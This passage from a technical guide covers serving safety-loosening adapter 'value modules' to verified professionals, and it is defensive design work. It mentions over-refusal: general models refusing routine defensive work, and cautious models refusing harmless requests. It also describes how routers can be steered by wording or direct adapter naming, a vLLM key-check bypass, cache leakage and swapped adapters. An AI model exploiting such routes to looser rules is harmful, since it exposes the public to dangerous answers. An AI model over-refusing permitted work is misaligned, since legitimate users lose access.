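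Monitoring also produces false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users each day, it would flag about 95 honest people and 10 impostors on the first day. Over 30 days it would flag about 2,800 honest people at least once, nearly as many as the original check turned away. A flag should therefore lead to a quick human review, perhaps with a temporary return to the default module, but not to an automatic ban.

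For most subjects, fewer answers should mean less harm. But where a single answer could be enough to cause harm, even 1,900 answers is too many, so the rules for those subjects should stay out of modules.

### Privacy

A check that keeps impostors out can put legitimate users' data at risk. The main objection in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) is that stored identity documents attract hackers. A breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord exposed about 70,000 government IDs. Users had uploaded them to appeal automated estimates that they might be minors, so the documents were collected because of mistakes in the behavioral check.

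In September 2026, a criminal service advertised 153 million scans of US and Canadian driver's licenses, reportedly from the company IDScan.net. The case shows how much data one verification company can hold, but it is weak evidence about online age checks because IDScan.net mainly checks IDs in shops and other physical locations. Kolas adds that a leaked face scan is especially serious because people can't change their faces.

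Anthropic and OpenAI reply that they keep the documents away from their own systems by using a contractor, Persona. For age checks, Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and gives OpenAI only the result and age information such as a date of birth. Anthropic can view a user's documents on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them.

Using a contractor only moves the risk, as the Discord breach shows. Deleting documents quickly helps more. If a contractor checks 1,000 people a day and deletes their documents after seven days, a thief could steal about 7,000 people's documents at any one time, compared with 365,000 if the contractor keeps them for a year. An intruder who goes unnoticed for a year could still copy each document as it arrives.

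Another reply is to use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. The European Union has an age-checking app based on it. Kolas objects that somebody still has to check an ID when the user sets up the app, and that a security consultant claimed to have broken a public version in under two minutes. The objection is fair, but the method could still let one organization check the ID instead of every website. It would suit an age limit better than the toxicologists' module, which also needs proof of a job that the user may later leave.

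Monitoring raises a separate privacy problem, because the operator has to store what professionals ask. A hospital's questions may include details about patients, and a security team's may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep this data in cloud storage that they control. The chemistry company could reduce the risk by asking users to leave out patients' names and deleting unflagged conversations after a fixed period.

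### People with a good reason who can't get in

Verification also gives the provider power over who can do certain work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

Some of the exclusions are deliberate. Daybreak isn't available in every region. When Anthropic decides whom to admit, it considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration and two certified testers to get Red Team Access, so a skilled new firm may have to wait.

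Other exclusions are mistakes. Anthropic warned in its earlier guide to the program that it would occasionally decline eligible applicants. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologized and told the users to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed check or explain the reason for it.

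The companies' main reply is that rejected applicants can still use the general models for everyday security work. Anthropic also grants applicants for a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application. The companies' reply is weaker if the general model often refuses routine defensive work, as the 2024 models in Campbell and colleagues' study did, because rejected applicants then can't rely on it for that work.

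A smaller operator can avoid some of these problems. The chemistry company could accept several kinds of proof, such as a professional license, a letter from a hospital or a reference from a verified colleague, so that nobody needs one particular document. It could tell rejected applicants which fact it failed to confirm without revealing how its fraud checks work. If a toxicologist has an urgent case but no approved account, a qualified staff member could answer the question directly.

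## Selecting, logging and withdrawing modules in service

Once the chemistry company has verified a toxicologist, its servers still have to choose a module for each of her requests. Most published methods for choosing adapters use only the text of the request, because their developers wanted to find the most useful adapter in a large collection. An operator of value modules also has to check that the user is allowed to use the chosen module.

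### How routers choose an adapter

One method is to match the request to a known task. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, do this with a router called LORAUTER. They collect a few example questions for each task, such as translation, and test the available adapters to find the best one for it. A separate model turns the examples into lists of numbers, and their average $e_i$ represents task $i$. When a request arrives, the router computes its list $e_x$ in the same way and scores each task:

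$$s_i = \frac{e_x \cdot e_i}{\lVert e_x\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The router blends the corrections from the adapters for the closest tasks, giving closer matches more weight. With 48 adapters, one for each test task, LORAUTER reached 101.2% of the performance achieved by always using the task's own adapter. It performed comparably when choosing from more than 1,500 adapters from Hugging Face.

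Routing each task to the highest-scoring adapter would be a bad way to choose value modules. Tan and colleagues' biology module got far more expert biology questions right than the base model, which refused most of them, so the router would send everyone's biology questions to the less restrictive module.

A router can also measure which adapter responds most strongly to a request. *SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) chooses the adapter with the largest correction, $\lVert B_iA_ix\rVert$, because adapters tend to respond more strongly to text like their training data. The adapters all share one matrix $A$, and *SEQR* splits each $B_i$ into $Q_iR_i$. Multiplying by $Q_i$ doesn't change a vector's length, so the server only has to compare the values of $\lVert R_iAx\rVert$. For 1,000 adapters of rank 8, this cuts the comparison from about 66 million operations to 64,000.

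The size of an adapter's response can be misleading. In one experiment, an adapter trained on encyclopedia entries gave the strongest average response to every dataset. Fleshman and Van Durme correct for this by comparing each response with the adapter's usual range. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction of the response instead of its size.

Other routers use a trained gate, a small network that learns from examples which adapters to apply. D Souza and colleagues point out that adding an adapter usually means retraining the gate. Fleshman and Van Durme also consider the gate a security risk when its training examples come from several protected collections, because someone with access to the router might extract information about those collections.

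Finally, a language model can choose among adapters as it would among tools. *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026) gives the base model a list of adapters with short descriptions, and the model calls one. With 30 adapters, it made an acceptable choice for 59 of 60 requests (98.3%), compared with 31.7% for keyword matching. With so few requests, the model's true rate could be as low as 91%.

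The model still depended on telltale words to choose an adapter, usually finding the right one when a request contained a word like "redact" but often using none when a request had no such word. The paper is inconsistent on the second point, since one of the question sets it gives as an example was routed correctly 95% of the time in its main results. On hard science questions that no adapter suited, routing lowered accuracy by 20.7 percentage points because the answers came in the wrong format. A router therefore also needs the option of choosing no adapter.

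### Relevance is not permission

None of the four methods takes account of who is asking. Even a perfectly accurate router would send a student's question about nerve agents to the toxicologists' module, because that module is the most relevant.

Users also choose their own words. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) showed that the wording of a request can steer routers that choose between models.

Some systems let a request name the module directly. In *EdgeLoRA* (2025), a design for serving adapters on small devices, a request that contains an adapter's identifier skips the selection step. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, lets the client name an adapter in the field that normally names the model, according to its *LoRA Adapters*. The permission check therefore has to cover modules that a request names as well as those the router picks.

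Language models are also unreliable at judging permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested them on database queries with formal access rules, using prompts, a separate verification step and an adapter trained for the task. It reports that models persistently granted access they shouldn't have and refused requests they should have allowed. The chemistry company can look up a toxicologist's permissions in a table, so it has no reason to use a model to infer them.

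### Why a router's safety results may not last

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied routers that send each request to one of several models to reduce harmful answers. Their main chat test covered 44 models and 393 requests for harmful content in seven categories. Their router used the text of a request to predict which models would give a harmful answer. Its AUC was 0.86 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests and 0.65 when the categories were new, where random guessing gives 0.5. The lower figure is more useful to an operator, since attackers and new customers won't limit their requests to the categories used in training.

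The result also depends on which single model researchers compare the router with. They usually choose the best one, but if they use the test results to identify it, they give that model an advantage no operator could have in practice. Bhatti and Vaddina found that choosing the model this way lowered its harm rate by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when they split the requests at random, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when they held out whole categories.

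When the single model was chosen from training data instead, its median difference from the router was zero. The router usually sent every new request to that same model. A harm score can also hide excessive caution. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

The exact figures are uncertain. Across all 44 models, the advantage from hindsight was 11.3 points when a harmful verdict from either of two AI judges was enough, but 1.2 points when one of the judges was used alone. Only three of seven safety datasets met the test Bhatti and Vaddina set in advance.

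These experiments compared whole models, so the percentages don't measure how well a router would choose between value modules, but the lessons about testing still apply. The chemistry company should test its router on kinds of requests it wasn't tuned on, and compare the results with a simple policy chosen beforehand, such as always using the default module. It should count wrong refusals as well as harmful answers. The stakes are different with value modules, because a wrong choice can apply the wrong rules to a user. Limiting the router to modules the user is allowed to use reduces that danger.

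### Checking permission first

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn that access controls can fail completely when a model trained on several restricted collections serves people with different privileges. Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) offered an early remedy in *AdapterSwap*, training a separate adapter for each access category. In their hospital example, a cardiologist and a finance employee both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The router ranks adapters by relevance but can select only those the user is allowed to use, so only the cardiologist's answer draws on patient records. *AC-LoRA* also selects adapters by similarity and permission.

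Fleshman and colleagues tested the restriction by having models complete documents from 21 websites. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A Mistral model's perplexity rose from 1.9 with every adapter available to 28.2 when they blocked the adapter trained on the relevant website. This is good evidence that blocking an adapter protects information that only that adapter contains.

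Blocking one module is less effective if others have similar abilities. When D Souza and colleagues denied their router access to the adapter trained for each task, the average score on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell only from 56.9 to 54.5, although the base model's own ability may account for much of the remaining score. Tan and colleagues' chemistry module also unlocked some biology answers, so blocking the biology module doesn't keep all of those answers from a chemist. The company should consider modules' measured effects as well as their names when deciding which ones belong in a user's scope.

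The server should remove forbidden modules before it ranks the rest. Suppose it has 20 modules, a user may have three of them, and the router keeps the two most relevant. If the server checks permission last, both may be forbidden, and the user gets neither, even if an allowed module would have helped. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes the same problem in document search, where filtering after the search still protects forbidden documents but can miss useful ones. If $S(u)$ is the authorization scope of user $u$ and $s(m,x)$ is the relevance of module $m$ to request $x$, the server should choose

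$$m^* = \underset{m \in S(u)}{\arg\max}\; s(m,x)$$

The wording of the request then affects only the choice among allowed modules. When a toxicologist asks how to treat a patient exposed to a nerve agent, the steps are:

1. **Authenticate.** The company's gateway, the only machine that accepts requests from outside, checks her login and gets her account number from it. It ignores anything in the message about who she is.
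2. **Look up the scope.** A permissions database on the company's own servers lists the default module, a poisoning-treatment module and a medical-terminology module for her account.
3. **Remove every other module.** The gateway discards the remaining 17. If her request had named one of them, the gateway would have rejected it and recorded the attempt.
4. **Route by relevance.** The router scores the three allowed modules and selects the one for poisoning treatment. It could select two only if they were an approved combination.
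5. **Verify and answer.** The server confirms that it has loaded the approved version, generates the answer and writes a log entry.

If a member of the public sends the same question, the scope contains only the default module, and the router has nothing to choose.

### When a module is missing or unverified

If a step fails, the server should apply the rules for an unknown member of the public. With a strict base model, that means using the default module. If the public's protection depends on a tightening module, the server has to stop the request when that module is missing.

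| Fault | What the server should do |
|---|---|
| The login is missing or has expired | Treat the user as a member of the public |
| The permissions database doesn't respond | Use the default module |
| A looser module is missing or has the wrong hash | Use the default module, tell the user and alert staff |
| The default module is missing or has the wrong hash | Stop the request |
| The router fails, or no specialist module fits | Use the default module |
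| The log isn't working | Turn off the looser modules until it is |

With these rules, an attacker who causes a fault can interrupt the service but can't get looser answers from it.

If a server checks a file's hash and then reopens the file to load it, someone could change the file in between, and the server would load data it never checked. Li, Ma and Yan (2026) point out this risk in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*. Their software avoids it by checking the data in memory and passing that same data to the model.

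An adapter can also load correctly but do nothing, for example because a setting multiplies its correction by zero. Li, Ma and Yan compared a model's answers with the adapter on, off and at zero strength, and the answers changed only when it was on. An operator can run the same comparison on a few fixed prompts after each restart.

Strict checks sometimes block legitimate changes. In Li, Ma and Yan's tests, an automatic update changed three entries in a machine's startup record, and their verifier withheld the adapter's decryption key. This was the right response to an unapproved change, but it could have left a hospital without its expert module. The company needs someone on call who can review and approve such changes.

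### Who may load modules while the system is running

Loading an adapter into a running server changes how the model behaves, so only a few administrators should be able to do it. vLLM disables this feature by default. Its *Security* documentation warns that loading adapters this way is "not a secure operation" and that operators who need it should restrict it to trusted administrators. The adapter documentation advises against using the feature in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

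With certain plug-ins, vLLM can also load an adapter the first time a client requests it. One of these plug-ins downloads the adapter from Hugging Face, and the documentation describes this as insecure. On the chemistry company's servers, such a download would bypass the private mirror and all the tests.

Red Hat recommends keeping `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` off and loading approved adapters when the server starts. It also advises operators to accept connections only from the gateway and set an alert for unexpected changes in the list of available models. That alert would not trigger if someone replaced an adapter with another of the same name, which vLLM allows when run-time loading is on, so operators should monitor adapter hashes as well as names.

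vLLM's access key protects the server's main functions, but not some others that can produce answers, pause the service or update the model's weights. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also describes a way to bypass the key check in versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. vLLM recommends putting the server behind another program that allows only requests for approved functions. The chemistry company's gateway can do this and also check permissions.

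### Keeping customers apart

Customers can share a base model, but their requests should stay separate. To save work, servers store the intermediate results of processing text in a KV cache and often reuse them when another request starts with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of the security of connections between AI models and outside tools, warns that this reuse can reveal one customer's prompts to another. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) raises the same concern and recommends secure isolation.

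The safest policy is not to share cached results between customers, although this makes the system somewhat slower. *Systematization of Knowledge* also recommends that each request carry a token identifying the customer, and that every component check the token before supplying data.

*Securing the Agent* argues that customers can safely share a model if only authorized documents enter each prompt. That may be enough when everyone uses the same weights, but a value module's adapter changes the model's intermediate results. If the server reused cached results from the looser module for a member of the public, the looser rules could affect that person's answer. The company should therefore keep a separate cache for each customer and module version.

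### What to record for every answer

After an incident, the company needs to find out which module produced an answer and why the user received it. A name like "toxicology" isn't enough, because the file behind it may have changed. For each answer, the log should contain:

- the time, account number and authorization scope;
- any module that the request named, and the module that the router chose;
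- the version and SHA-256 hash of every module applied, taken from the data in memory;
- the hash of the base model and, for a combination, the strength of each module;
- the versions of the router and the filters;
- any fault that made the server use the default module.

At about 500 bytes per entry, logging a million answers a day would take 500 megabytes a day, or about 183 gigabytes a year. The entries don't need to include the questions or answers, which may contain patient details. The company can store those separately and delete them sooner. It should keep the log on a machine where the model server can add entries but not change old ones.

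Shekar and Krishnan note that calling adapters by name leaves a record people can inspect later, whereas merging their weights hides what each adapter contributed. The log for a merged model should therefore record the merged file's hash and refer to the list of its ingredients.

### Repeating the refusal tests

Tests before release can't detect later mistakes in the permissions database, the router or the loading process, so the company should keep testing the live service with accounts that represent different users, such as a member of the public and a toxicologist. These tests must go through the gateway, because requests sent directly to the model would skip the permission checks.

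Even a small test can detect when an account gets the wrong module. At the rates Tan and colleagues measured, a public test account that asks 20 expert chemistry questions should get about 0.7 answers on average under the default rules, and 18.6 if it gets the looser module by mistake. The company could run this test hourly. Detecting a gradual change of a few percentage points requires the larger tests described earlier, perhaps weekly and after each update.

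The company should also add new questions regularly, including some from unfamiliar categories, as Bhatti and Vaddina's results suggest. Keeping some questions fixed makes it easier to compare one week with the next.

### Withdrawing a module

If the company finds that the poisoning-treatment module leaks dangerous biology answers, it should act in this order:

1. **Block it at the gateway.** Removing the module from every user's scope takes effect on the next request, with no need to restart any servers.
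2. **End open conversations that used it.** Their earlier answers are still part of the text that the model processes, so users should start again under the default rules.
3. **Unload it and clear the caches.** Serving systems often keep local copies. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for its Dynamo system, explains that Dynamo automatically saves downloaded adapters in a local folder.
4. **Ban its hash.** This stops someone from loading the old version again, even if its signature is still valid.
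5. **Repeat the refusal tests.** They should show that former users of the module now get the default rules.
6. **Search the log.** It will show who received answers from the module, so the company can review the dangerous ones and warn users about any that were wrong.

Withdrawal is most complete when each module is a separate file. Fleshman and colleagues train each adapter on separate data, so they can remove a document by retraining only the adapter that learned from it. In their experiments, the retrained weights amounted to less than 0.1% of the base model's parameters. Deleting a module's file doesn't change any model the module was merged into, so the operator has to rebuild those models.

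Compression can cause a similar problem when a system saves memory by storing many adapters in terms of shared patterns derived from all of them. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) explains that removing one user requires recomputing the shared patterns, which takes more computation as the collection grows. Until the operator recomputes them, other users' adapters still depend partly on the withdrawn one. A trained gate may also retain information from the withdrawn module's examples, so the operator may have to retrain the gate too.

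None of these steps can remove copies that have left the company's control. Encrypting the module can prevent such copies. In Li, Ma and Yan's system, the adapter's owner releases the decryption key only after checking the server, which then decrypts the adapter in protected memory. The cloud provider never receives a readable file. The owner can refuse to release the key the next time the server starts, but a server already running keeps the decrypted adapter until someone stops it.

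This protection added only about a quarter of a second per request, but the system runs on an ordinary processor, where an 8-billion-parameter model took an average of 11 seconds to respond. In a separate comparison, a graphics card with its own hardware protection generated text about 37 times as fast. Li, Ma and Yan warn that their checks don't rule out leaks through timing or other side effects of the computation.
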